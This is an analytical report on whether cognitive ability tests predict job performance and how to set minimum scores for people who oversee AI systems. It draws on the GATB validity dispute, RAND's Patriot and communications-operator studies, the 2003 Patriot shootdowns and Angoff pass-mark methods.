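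**r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))**

Here r is the correlation among employees, and u is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the employees'. If the two groups vary equally, u is 1 and the formula leaves r unchanged. Some researchers report the inverse of this ratio, so a value of 0.67 in their papers corresponds to a u of about 1.5.

The 1998 estimate shows both corrections at work. It began with an average observed correlation of 0.28 in GATB studies of jobs of medium complexity. Dividing by √0.60 gives 0.36. With a u of 1.5, the formula then gives:

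**(0.36 × 1.5) / √(1 + 0.36² × 1.25) = 0.54 / 1.08 = 0.50**

The published figure is 0.51, and rounding probably accounts for the difference. The first correction added 0.08 and the second about 0.15, so the result depends heavily on u.

The first correction also depends on the reliability assumed for supervisors' ratings. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, reviewed 467 technical reports on the GATB and found 39 studies in which more than one supervisor had rated the same people. The average reliability was 0.70. With that value, the first correction would raise 0.28 only to 0.33.

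### From 0.51 to 0.31

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published the 0.51 figure for ability tests in 1998, in a summary of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. Other researchers had cited the summary more than 6,500 times by 2023. Work samples did slightly better than ability tests, at 0.54, and structured interviews did equally well, at 0.51. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers by set rules. Schmidt and Hunter nevertheless treated general mental ability as the main predictor, and judged each other method by how much it improved predictions when added to an ability test.

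In their 2022 review, Sackett and colleagues accepted the correction formula but objected to how researchers had applied it. Calculating u requires the spread of scores among applicants, which normally only predictive studies record. Researchers had taken u from those studies and applied it to all studies, including the much more numerous concurrent ones. But employers in concurrent studies had almost never used the test to hire. They had used something else, such as an interview, which narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that the two correlate.

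That indirect narrowing is usually small. Suppose an employer hires the half of its applicants who score highest in an interview, and interview scores correlate 0.5 with the ability test. The standard deviation of the employees' test scores will be about 92% of the applicants'. If the employer had selected on the test itself, it would be 60%. Sackett and colleagues found no common selection method that correlated with ability much above 0.5.

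The GATB studies had a different problem, because they recorded no applicant scores. Hunter had pooled the employees from every job and used the spread of their scores in place of the applicants'. Sackett and colleagues considered the resulting u of 1.5 implausible, because employers would have had to hire by a method that correlated at least 0.8 with the GATB. A later set of 264 GATB studies with similar procedures gave a u of 1.06.

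They therefore dropped the range correction for ability tests and averaged four sets of results: the earlier and later GATB studies, a European meta-analysis and a British one. The average was 0.31. About three-quarters of the fall from 0.51 came from dropping the range correction, and the rest from including later studies and jobs of every complexity. The estimate for structured interviews fell less, to 0.42, and now ranked first.

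### The critics' replies

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, set out conditions under which concurrent studies suffer from serious range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, agreed that this can happen, but only when the hiring method correlates above 0.7 with the test and the employer accepts a tenth of applicants or fewer. They found it implausible that the average study met both conditions. They also said researchers should correct for range restriction whenever they have sound figures for the applicants.

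Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argued that employers select for ability even when they don't test it, and that people tend to move into jobs that suit their ability. Employers look for people who can plan, solve problems and learn from experience, and they ask for educational qualifications that go with ability. The first argument fairly challenges the idea that hiring barely narrows the range of ability. But people mostly sort themselves into suitable jobs before they apply, which narrows the range among applicants, and an employer choosing from those applicants cannot restore the wider range.

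In the most detailed reply, *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) pointed out that the GATB manual reports the spread of scores in every sample. They wrote that Hunter had used those figures, whereas Sackett and colleagues had reasoned about what the spread ought to be. If employees' scores vary less than those of the wider workforce, the range has been restricted, even if the cause is unknown. Earlier research had also found similar validities in predictive and concurrent studies, which would be odd if range restriction affected only the predictive ones. They also objected to the preference for leaving out doubtful corrections, arguing that "conservative estimates are by definition biased estimates".

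The workforce as a whole may not be the right comparison, since Sackett's own 1994 study found that applicants for particular jobs vary about 10% less. Ones and Viswesvaran argue that researchers could simply adjust for this difference. Doing so would lower Hunter's u from 1.5 to 1.35 and the estimate from about 0.50 to 0.46, which is still far above 0.31.

But researchers disagree on how much the GATB samples varied. The table shows the formula's results for four published ratios, starting from 0.36 each time.

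| Origin of the ratio | Employees' spread as a share of the comparison group's | u | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (1983) | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.50 |
| Salgado and Moscoso | 0.73 | 1.37 | 0.47 |
| A 2014 reanalysis by Berry and others | 0.88 | 1.14 | 0.40 |
| The 264 later GATB studies | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| No correction | – | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The ratio from the technical reports deserves more weight than Hunter's because Salgado and Moscoso recalculated it from a larger set of studies. It supports the critics' claim that the samples were narrower than the workforce, but it also suggests that Hunter overcorrected. A 10% adjustment for the narrower range of applicants would bring the corrected figure down to 0.43. For jobs of medium complexity in the twentieth century, a value between about 0.35 and 0.45 fits this evidence better than 0.51 or 0.31, and the 0.31 figure also covers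 simpler jobs.

For overseers, the right correction depends on who applies. When a hospital chooses which of its doctors will supervise a diagnostic system, medical school has already narrowed the pool. A figure corrected to the range of scores in the whole workforce would therefore overstate how well the test distinguishes between those doctors. A company recruiting raters from the general public has a much wider pool, so the larger correction makes more sense there.

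Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, called any use of corrected validities in selection dubious. This goes too far for the correction for unreliable supervisor ratings, since an employer cares about the work and not about one supervisor's opinion of it. The criticism is still a useful reminder that the 1998 figure of 0.51 is an estimate calculated from studies whose average correlation was 0.28.

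### Studies since 2000

All the GATB data are decades old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was 0.16. Correcting for unreliable ratings, and for range restriction in the predictive studies only, raised it to 0.22. An earlier conference version, which Sackett co-wrote, gave a corrected figure of 0.23.

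The disputed corrections don't account for all of this drop, because the raw correlations also fell. Across all jobs, they averaged 0.25 in the earlier GATB studies, 0.21 in the later ones and 0.16 in studies from this century. Sackett and colleagues report that the researchers suggest this is because manufacturing has shrunk and teamwork has grown. Supervisors now rate cooperation and helpfulness as well as the quantity and quality of work, and cognitive ability has less to do with how cooperative and helpful people are.

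Ones and Viswesvaran, commenting on the conference version, doubted this. They argued that work has become more complex, which should make ability matter more. They also suspected that the sample was skewed. By 2000 most specialists considered the value of ability tests settled, so the published studies may have been those with contrary results or those promoting a new kind of test. They offered no data to support this. They also objected that the 82 concurrent studies got no range correction, which repeats the old dispute.

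If the explanation is right, the correlation of 0.22 may understate how well cognitive tests predict the performance of overseers whose main task is to find mistakes. Catching a mistake, such as a wrong dose, has more to do with the quality of the work itself, which is the older idea of job performance, than with being a good colleague. The recent studies do not settle this because they used ratings of overall performance.

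In *A critical review of the use of cognitive ability testing*, Woods and Patterson (2024) proposed immediately giving ability tests less weight in hiring for graduate and higher professional jobs, and eventually removing them. Several of the earlier critics, including Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which supports the tests' continued use in hiring and admissions. A recent handbook chapter by Kuncel, Bazian and Hazboun reviews research on both sides of the debate over whether psychologists had overestimated the link between test scores and job performance.

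### Complex work, training and job knowledge

Cognitive tests predict performance better in more complex jobs, a pattern that averages over all jobs hide and that both sides can use. In the GATB data that Ones and Viswesvaran present, the observed correlation with job performance was 0.13 for unskilled jobs, 0.21 for semiskilled jobs, 0.26 for technicians and skilled workers, and 0.32 for professionals and managers. These figures are uncorrected, so the rise does not depend on the choice of u. Correction would probably make it steeper, because Salgado and Moscoso found the most range restriction in the most complex jobs. Their corrected estimates are 0.32 for low complexity, 0.44 for medium and 0.50 for high.

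An engineer who reviews an agent's code and a doctor who approves insulin doses both do complex work by this measure, but a person who checks a chatbot's answer for banned words does not. A cognitive minimum would therefore be easier to justify for the engineer and the doctor, which is another reason to set standards by task rather than for "overseers" in general.

Ability tests predict how well people learn a job better than they predict how well people do it. Salgado and Moscoso's corrected correlations between test scores and training success are 0.55, 0.58 and 0.62 for jobs of low, medium and high complexity. Some of this advantage may come from how training success is measured, since many people who are good at tests get good training grades for the same reason. Sackett and colleagues still regard cognitive ability as the best available predictor where training is long and expensive,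 though they note that nobody had yet rechecked whether the training figures were overcorrected for range restriction.

The training results matter here because overseers' work keeps changing. A new version of a model can make different mistakes from the last, and the overseer has to learn to recognize them. An ability test should help to find people who learn this quickly, but it is worse at predicting whether they will keep checking afterwards.

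Psychologists distinguish between maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try their hardest for a short time, and typical performance, which is what they do from day to day. In the 1980s, the US Army's Project A had soldiers do tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off each correct step. Most people make an effort under those conditions, and ability predicts the results relatively well. Typical performance also depends on motivation. In medium-complexity jobs, Salgado and Moscoso put the validity of ability tests at 0.55 for predicting performance on work samples, 0.44 for supervisors' ratings and 0.37 for production records, although relatively few studies used measures other than ratings.

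If overseers know that an exam contains planted errors, it measures something close to their maximum performance, whereas ordinary oversight depends on their typical performance. A cognitive ability test may therefore predict exam scores better than it predicts job performance, and an employer who validated the test only against the exam would overestimate how well it predicts performance on the job.

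Kulikowski and other defenders of cognitive tests argue that ability improves job performance largely because people with higher ability learn more about the work and learn it faster. If this is right, a test of what people already know about the job should capture much of what an ability test would show.

The published averages allow a rough check. Job knowledge correlates 0.40 with performance and 0.48 with ability, and ability correlates 0.31 with performance. Among people with equal job knowledge, the weight left for ability is:

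**(0.31 − 0.40 × 0.48) / (1 − 0.48²) = 0.15**

About half of the link between ability and performance disappears once job knowledge is accounted for. The two tests together have a correlation of 0.42 with performance, compared with 0.40 for the knowledge test alone. This result is only approximate because the three correlations behind it come from different sets of studies, and the ability test would add more if the estimated correlation between ability and performance were higher. Still, the result suggests testing experienced radiologists or programmers on their knowledge of the field first. Ability is more informative for untrained newcomers, who have little job knowledge to test.

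### What a correlation of 0.3 means in practice

With a correlation of 0.3, a test score is weak evidence of how well one person will do the job. If a candidate scores one standard deviation above average on the test, at about the 84th percentile, the best guess for their job performance is 0.3 standard deviations above average, or the 62nd percentile. They still have about a 38% chance of performing below average. An employer who picks two candidates at random and hires the one with the higher score will choose the better worker about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

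The same correlation is more useful over many hires. Suppose a company needs 1,000 raters and calls a rater poor if their performance would fall in the bottom fifth of all applicants. It would hire about 200 poor raters if it chose at random from all applicants, and about 133 if it chose only from the top half on the test. The table gives results for other validities, assuming scores and performance are normally distributed and linearly related.

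| Validity | Expected performance of a candidate at the 84th percentile on the test | Chance that the higher scorer of two is the better worker | Poor performers among 1,000 hires from the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th percentile | 50% | 200 |
| 0.2 | 58th percentile | 56% | 155 |
| 0.3 | 62nd percentile | 60% | 133 |
| 0.4 | 66th percentile | 63% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 69th percentile | 67% | 87 |

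Even under the 1998 estimate, 87 of the 1,000 would be poor performers, and the company would have turned away many people who would have done well. At any plausible validity, a cognitive test cannot prove that a particular overseer is competent. Testing can reduce the number of weak overseers in a large group, but other checks have to find the ones who remain.

Validity also varies around these averages from one workplace to another. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the true validity of ability tests is below 0.13 in about a tenth of settings and above 0.49 in another tenth. Some of this variation comes from differences in job complexity, and some from differences in what employers counted as good performance. An organisation with several hundred overseers could run its own study instead of relying on the average.

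### Methods that predict as well or better

Methods closely tied to the job do well in the revised ranking. The table compares the 1998 figures with Sackett and colleagues' revised ones. The last column shows the validity that each method should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
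| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

If the estimate from this century's studies replaced 0.31, the ability test would drop from fifth to twelfth in the full list of methods. That comparison is unfair because the figures for most other methods still rest on older studies, and nobody knows how far they would fall if researchers also re-estimated them from this century's studies.

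Structured interviews predict job performance best on average, but their quality varies widely. Kulikowski points out that an employer has to develop a good one for each job, whereas an ability test is cheap, ready to use and suitable for almost any job. Untrained staff can give the test, and it leaves less room for an interviewer's prejudices. This is a strong argument for ability tests at a firm that must screen thousands of raters, but a weaker one at a hospital choosing ten doctors to oversee a system that affects patients' lives.

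Job knowledge tests predict performance better when they match the job. The average observed correlation was 0.31 in 59 studies whose tests covered the job in question, but only 0.22 across all 164 studies, which included mismatches such as a mechanical test for stenographers. For someone who oversees a hiring system, the relevant knowledge would include what the vacancies require and which grounds for rejection are unlawful. A general quiz on how AI works might predict that person's performance poorly.

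Work samples resemble the forced-error mode that Spain's supervisory agency proposes, because the candidate does the overseer's task on cases with known answers. Their revised validity is 0.33, only slightly higher than the ability test's. But that figure measures how well work samples predict performance as employers define it, mostly through supervisors' ratings. If the ratings miss errors that overseers let through, a low correlation may be due to flaws in the ratings rather than in the work sample. A good work sample is arguably a better measure of oversight performance than the ratings used to validate it.

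Years of experience barely predict job performance and are the weakest predictor in the table, yet an employer relies on them when it assigns oversight to whoever has been there longest. Yu and colleagues also found that experience barely predicted which radiologists would gain most from AI.

Employers can combine methods, and Sackett and colleagues calculated the joint validity of six: an ability test, a structured interview, a scored questionnaire about past experience, a situational judgement test, and measures of integrity and conscientiousness. With the revised figures, validity was 0.61 for all six and 0.56 without the ability test, a drop of 0.05. With the older figures, the drop was 0.20. Some employers may now decide that the gain is too small to justify using an ability test, given that ability tests also show the largest gap in average scores between Black and white applicants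 of any method on the list. A developer that recruits raters with no relevant experience and has no time for interviews has fewer alternatives, so the ability test may still be its most useful single measure.

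## Aptitude and the supervision of automated systems: the Patriot studies

Most research on aptitude and job performance concerns people who do the work themselves. Operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence system have a job closer to an AI overseer's. Patriot's software tracks aircraft and missiles, identifies them and works out which to engage, while a small crew watches a console and can intervene. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, compared operators' performance with their AFQT scores. The Army later investigated why Patriot units had shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

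*Optimizing Operator Performance on Advanced Training Simulators* (Hawley, Howard and Martellaro, 1982) described Patriot's two modes two years before the Army fielded the system. In automatic mode, the computer runs most of an engagement without people. In semi-automatic mode, the computer assists but the operators decide which targets to fire at and when. These modes roughly correspond to human-on-the-loop and human-in-the-loop oversight.

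Analysts expected Patriot to perform worse in semi-automatic mode, because people are slow, make errors and can take in only a limited amount of information at once. The Army still made semi-automatic the normal mode, because it distrusted automation and was concerned about hitting friendly aircraft. Lawmakers make a similar trade-off when they require human oversight of an AI that is usually more accurate than its overseer. Hawley and colleagues listed operator selection among the problems such systems raised.

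### Simulated air battles

Ten years later, *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, 1992) reported tests of 315 soldiers on a Patriot simulator, 218 from operational units and 97 still in training. The simulated battles included point defense, area defense, mixed tasks and a battalion scenario. The researchers measured how well each soldier protected the sites, destroyed hostile aircraft and conserved missiles.

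The table shows the results they predicted for each AFQT category, as reported in Jennifer Kavanagh's 2005 RAND review, *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel*.

| Outcome | I | II | IIIA | IIIB | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits on defended sites (maximum 28) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Hostile aircraft destroyed (maximum 78) | 53 | 51 | 48 | 45 | 42 |
| Missiles used for 10 tactically correct kills | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
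| Score for mixed defence | 65 | 57 | 46 | 39 | 30 |
| Score for battlefield survival | 68 | 58 | 46 | 37 | 26 |

Operators in Category IV destroyed about a fifth fewer aircraft than those in Category I and let through 40% more hits. Neighbouring categories differ much less, with IIIB and IV separated by one hit, three aircraft and one missile.

The last two rows are almost certainly percentile ranks, although Kavanagh's review labels them probabilities of success. They match the ranks that the study's regression coefficients imply. A Category IV soldier would therefore be expected to do better than about 30% of operators at mixed defence, which is different from succeeding 30% of the time. Ranks also make the gap look larger than the counts do, because a modest difference in aircraft destroyed can move an operator past many others.

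Orvis and colleagues concluded that moving up one AFQT category had at least as much effect as a year of operator experience or frequent training. The coefficients show where this comes from. In the mixed scenario, each percentile point on the AFQT went with 0.012 standard deviations better protection of the defended sites, and each month of experience with 0.017. The middle of Category IIIA is 17 points above the middle of IIIB, so:

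**one category: 17 × 0.012 = 0.20 standard deviations**

**one year: 12 × 0.017 = 0.20 standard deviations**

For most other outcomes, moving up one aptitude category had a larger effect than an additional year of experience. But the estimates for experience are imprecise, and in this example the effect of a year could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.37. The comparison also leaves out part of what soldiers gain from service. At the same aptitude and length of experience, soldiers in operational units beat trainees by about 0.5 standard deviations at saving missiles in the mixed scenario, five times the effect of moving up one category. This may be because they had practiced as a crew, or because the weakest trainees never reached a unit. Soldiers in units had no clear advantage at protecting sites.

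In the battalion scenario, however, aptitude had no clear effect on protecting sites or saving missiles, although higher scorers still made more tactically correct kills. A battalion's command post normally chooses which unit engages which target. If the simulation copied this arrangement, operators may have had fewer decisions in which aptitude could matter.

These effects are modest, in line with the correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 found in other jobs. If the simulation followed the doctrine of the time, participants were making firing decisions. The Army came to rely on automatic mode only after the 1991 Gulf War, so the study is weaker evidence about operators who mainly monitor automated decisions.

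### Teams of communications operators

In a companion RAND study, *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators*, Winkler, Fernandez and Polich (1992) tested soldiers who set up battlefield communications networks. Groups of three had to get a network running on a simulator within a time limit, with two soldiers at terminals and one at a relay between them. The study included 84 groups from active units and 240 groups of recent training graduates.

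In a separate test, 187 groups of graduates looked for faults in a network. The researchers planted six faults per group, two in each of three ten-minute trials. The symptoms included red alarm lights, wrong meter readings and buzzers that failed to sound. The table gives the predicted results.

| Group's average AFQT category | Units that got the network running | Graduates who got the network running | Graduates who found three or more faults |
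|---|---|---|---|
| I | 89% | 76% | 66% |
| II | 80% | 60% | 49% |
| IIIA | 63% | 40% | 29% |
| IIIB | 47% | 25% | 17% |
| IV | 29% | 13% | 9% |

Few groups averaged as high as Category I or as low as Category IV, so the top and bottom rows are extrapolations. In the middle of the table, a difference of one category changed the chance of getting the network running by about 15 to 20 percentage points. Experience mattered about as much, since unit members in Category IIIB did better than graduates in IIIA.

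Judith Fernandez analysed the fault-finding data further and found that changing the course syllabus made roughly as much difference as 22 percentile points of average aptitude, according to the RAND review's summary of her work. An employer can change the training of existing staff, but would have to replace some of them to raise their average aptitude.

### Averages and minimums

A minimum standard makes most sense for a team if its weakest member determines how well it does. A later analysis of the communications teams found instead that the group's average AFQT score predicted success better than its lowest or highest score, even though one badly configured terminal can stop the whole link. Once the average was in the model, neither the lowest nor the highest score added statistically significant predictive power. According to Winkler and colleagues, each additional member in the top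 half of the AFQT scale raised the chance of success by about 8 percentage points.

A strong member can therefore make up for a weak one, which a minimum for each person doesn't take into account. Suppose a mixed team has members at the 20th, 60th and 90th percentiles. Their average is 57, which gives an active-unit team a 63% chance of getting the network running. A uniform team with all three members at the 35th percentile has about a 41% chance. Under a minimum at the 31st percentile, the mixed team would fail and the uniform one would pass.

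Replacing the mixed team's weakest member with someone at the 31st percentile would raise the team's chance only from 63% to about 66%. The minimum still helps because it raises the average, but an organisation could improve team results more by spreading its best people across teams.

The fault-finding results are less clear. Among the individual scores, only the relay operator's had a statistically significant effect, and its estimated effect was more than three times that of either terminal operator's score. The difference between positions could be due to chance. If it is real, a higher standard for the person in the central position would help more than the same minimum for everyone.

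Whether the average is the right guide for a team of AI overseers depends on how their decisions combine. Suppose two people review every output separately, either can block it, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. If one catches 90% and the other 30%, the average is the same but together they catch 93%, so the stronger reviewer matters most. But if they divide the outputs between them, the weaker reviewer misses 70% of the errors in their half, and no one else checks it. A minimum for each person is most useful when reviewers divide the outputs or when one person oversees a system alone.

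### The 2003 shootdowns

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre considered a friendly-fire rate of 18% unacceptable and asked the Army Research Laboratory to find the cause. The causes are more useful to study than the rate itself, because with only 11 engagements the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

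The review traced the errors to decisions made years before the war. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) recounts that operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified the objects it detected. The developers did not fully fix the fault, and the Army did not teach operators about it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the organisation's culture stressed "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key crew positions. The Army's own board of inquiry called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

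The crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide. The F/A-18 case turned on a misunderstanding about the mode, which Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes step by step:

- After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing.
- Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare.
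- The batteries under that officer were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once.
- The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18.

The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

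The reviewers found that the crews lacked expertise, a word they deliberately chose over "training". They did not list low aptitude among the causes. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) defines expertise as the ability to think critically about a developing situation, drawing on extensive technical and tactical knowledge. Reaching even a journeyman's level takes several years of full-time work, and the Army's personnel system moved people on too soon. Higher aptitude should help people learn faster, but it does not replace those years of work.

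The review and the RAND study can both be right, because they address different questions. The RAND study examined why some operators did better than others, while the review examined why the whole air defence branch was prone to a particular mistake. If every crew learns to trust the software without question, that habit cannot explain differences between crews, and selecting cleverer recruits may not remove it. The review did not set out to compare high and low scorers, so its lack of findings on aptitude is not evidence that aptitude made no difference.

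Hawley was not neutral, since he had warned in a 1992 paper that the Army was relying too much on automatic mode, and the review's conclusions agree with that warning. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions a month after the review's first briefing. It recommended training crews on confusing scenarios that include surprises, and giving people more control over engagements.

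The Army then added a "Weapon Safe" setting, which prevents the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents. Improving the crews was harder. Before a later test of new software, the unit completed its scheduled training, but individuals and crews did not reach the performance objectives, a shortfall that a record of completed training would not have revealed. According to Hawley, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent in the test.

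By 2017, Hawley doubted that even good training would be enough. He wrote that expecting people to supervise a complex automated system reliably is in many respects unreasonable. If so, a minimum standard could at best identify the people who fail least often, and the system's designers would have to provide the rest of the protection.

### Attention and working memory

The general who requested the review described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Watching for rare events is a different skill from reasoning well, and people with high aptitude might be no better at it, or might get bored more easily.

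*Aptitude Level and the Acquisition of Skills and Knowledges* (Fox, Taylor and Caylor, 1969) describes an early Army experiment in which recruits sat in front of a panel of flashing white lights. Twenty times in about 37 minutes, the white lights stopped and a red one came on, and the recruit had to press a lever as fast as possible. The high-aptitude group had AFQT scores from 90 to 99 and the low-aptitude group from 10 to 21.

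In the simple version, with one lever, the 15 low scorers were slower and less consistent than the 17 high scorers. They also pressed the lever without a red light an average of 3.0 times, compared with 1.0 for the high scorers. In a harder version, recruits had to choose the correct lever from four. The low scorers were again slower, but the difference in errors (3.5 compared with 2.2) could have been due to chance.

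The results are evidence against the idea that high scorers are worse at dull monitoring, at least for half an hour. But they are weak evidence about oversight. The red light stayed on until the recruit responded, so nobody could miss it altogether, and recognising it took no judgement. Fox and colleagues also compared people from opposite ends of the scale, which shows that a difference exists but not where to set a minimum score.

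Patriot operators also need situation awareness, the ability to notice what is happening, understand what it means and anticipate what will follow. This depends partly on working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it. The officer in the F/A-18 case had to keep track of the batteries' mode while dealing with an apparent missile attack. People with more working memory might make fewer such slips. They also tend to score higher on tests of general mental ability, so working memory may explain part of the link RAND found.

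The AFQT cannot settle the question because it does not measure working memory or sustained attention separately. An organisation choosing people to watch a mostly reliable system could learn more from a long monitoring exercise with a few planted errors than from an AFQT score.

### From radar displays to code

Supervising Patriot has much in common with overseeing AI. In both cases, the system's errors are rare and hard to predict, long periods without trouble encourage people to stop checking, and new software changes which errors occur. But reviewing an AI's code or reasoning is a different kind of work from watching a radar display.

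Time is the most obvious difference. An engineer reviewing code can usually spend minutes or hours on it, run tests and ask a colleague. This removes much of the pressure the Patriot crews faced and makes quick reactions somewhat less valuable. It also means that an engineer who skips the check has usually chosen to, rather than run out of time.

A code reviewer's decision is also less well defined than a Patriot operator's. The operator chooses mainly between firing and holding fire, and has a few known facts to consider about each track, such as its speed and altitude. The reviewer first has to work out what the program should do, which requires more reasoning and more knowledge of the subject. Aptitude may therefore matter more in code review than it did for Patriot, but so may training in programming.

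For this kind of work, the communications troubleshooters are a closer precedent than the Patriot operators. They had to reason from symptoms to causes, and the researchers knew where the faults were. Groups in aptitude Category II were nearly three times as likely as groups in Category IIIB to find at least three faults. However, the troubleshooters knew that something was wrong, whereas a code reviewer often has no warning and must first suspect a fault in work that appears finished and correct.

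Unlike a radar display, an AI can also give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. The explanation may help a reader who follows each step find the mistake, but it may reassure one who does not. The Patriot simulations did not test the ability to find a flaw in a plausible argument, which probably depends on both aptitude and knowledge.

A person supervising many AI agents at once is more like the Patriot crew. They see status reports rather than the work itself, and may have to stop an agent before it does damage. As in the F/A-18 case, a supervisor who does not know which agents can act without approval may set one off with an instruction meant only to prepare it. A test for that job should check whether candidates know, at any given moment, what each agent is permitted to do.

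## How a minimum score is chosen

A test can show that one candidate is better than another without showing whether either is good enough, so someone still has to pick the lowest acceptable score. Researchers have looked for a score below which performance drops sharply, which would make the choice easy, but they haven't found one. An organisation that sets a minimum is therefore deciding how much poor performance it will tolerate and how much it will pay to avoid the rest.

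### Why the data supply no threshold

In 1990 the psychologists Coward and Sackett looked for bends in the relationship between test scores and job performance, using 174 studies of the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery. They found bends about as often as chance would produce them. A straight line fitted well, so an extra point on the test went with about the same gain in performance for low scorers as for high scorers.

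Studies like these can miss a bend in the relationship between ability and performance at the very top of the scale, where there are few people. *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings* tested the "good-enough" hypothesis that ability above a certain level brings no further gain in performance. The results favoured the view that greater ability continues to improve performance.

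A bend can still appear when performance is measured as pass or fail. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a review for the US Defense Department, describes a RAND study of about 14,000 infantrymen that counted the months served by soldiers who could pass a job test. The count generally rose with aptitude, but often not in a straight line. One likely reason is that nearly all soldiers with high aptitude pass, so extra aptitude can hardly raise their pass rate. An employer could mistake the point where such a curve flattens for a natural minimum, but that point would move if the job test had a different pass mark.

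Many people with low scores do good work. If a test's validity is 0.51, about 22% of people who score at the 10th percentile outperform the average worker. If the validity is 0.31, the lower figure in the dispute over validity, about 34% do.

A minimum test score does not guarantee a minimum level of performance, because test scores predict performance imperfectly. Suppose an employer rejects the bottom 30% of applicants on a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.31 with job performance. The average performance of the remaining applicants is only 0.15 standard deviations higher than that of all applicants, and their performance varies almost as much. The National Research Council concluded that policy makers have to judge whether the whole mix of good and poor performers that a minimum score would produce is acceptable.

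Even if a higher score is always better, an employer can hire the highest scorers without setting a minimum only if everyone applies at once. Military recruiters see applicants one at a time, in offices across the country, and good applicants take other jobs while they wait. A minimum lets a recruiter decide on the spot. It also keeps out people who would do more harm than leaving the post empty, a risk the council noted in jobs that involve delicate machinery or danger to life.

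### Expert judgement of a borderline candidate

A percentile is a poor starting point for a minimum because it only compares people with each other. Someone at the 70th percentile on the AFQT may be far more or far less able than the job requires. Setting a pass mark by expert judgement ties the score to the work instead. William Angoff, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, described the best-known way of doing this in 1971:

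1. A panel of people who know the job agree on a description of a candidate who is only just good enough.
2. For each question, each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly.
3. Each expert adds up the estimates, which gives the score they would expect from the borderline candidate.
4. The panel averages the experts' totals to get the pass mark. Many panels first discuss their differences, look at how real candidates did, and revise their estimates.

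The table applies the method to an invented test with 20 seeded errors. Each expert estimates the chance that a barely competent overseer would catch an error of each type.

| Type of error | Number in test | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 5 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moderate | 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Subtle | 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Expected score | 20 | 15.25 | 17.5 | 12 |

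The average is 14.9, so the pass mark would be 15. The method adjusts for difficulty, so the pass mark would rise if the organisation replaced the subtle errors with obvious ones. This matters for overseers because some errors are much harder to catch than others, as Dissanayake and colleagues found.

The table also shows the method's weakness, which is that the result depends on who sits on the panel. Expert B alone would have set the mark at 17 or 18, and Expert C at 12. Experts may also forget how hard an error is for someone less skilled to spot, and nobody has much experience of the mistakes a new AI model makes. Giving the test to a few dozen working overseers would show whether the estimates are realistic.

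The US military tried similar methods in the 1980s. According to the council's 1991 review, Air Force researchers set a minimum acceptable performance for each task in one specialty. Navy researchers used the Delphi technique, in which experts give their judgements separately, see a summary of the others' answers and then revise their own. This approach also requires setting the share of staff who must reach the minimum, because no entrance test can ensure that all of them will.

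### Comparing good and poor performers

Another method is to give the test to two groups whose competence the organisation already knows, one that does the job well and one that does it badly, and plot each group's scores. The two curves usually overlap, and the usual pass mark is the score where they cross. Suppose good overseers catch 80% of errors on average and poor ones catch 60%. On a test with 20 equally hard errors, the curves cross between 14 and 15, so the pass mark would be 15. An organisation can set it higher if it considers passing a bad overseer worse than failing a good one.

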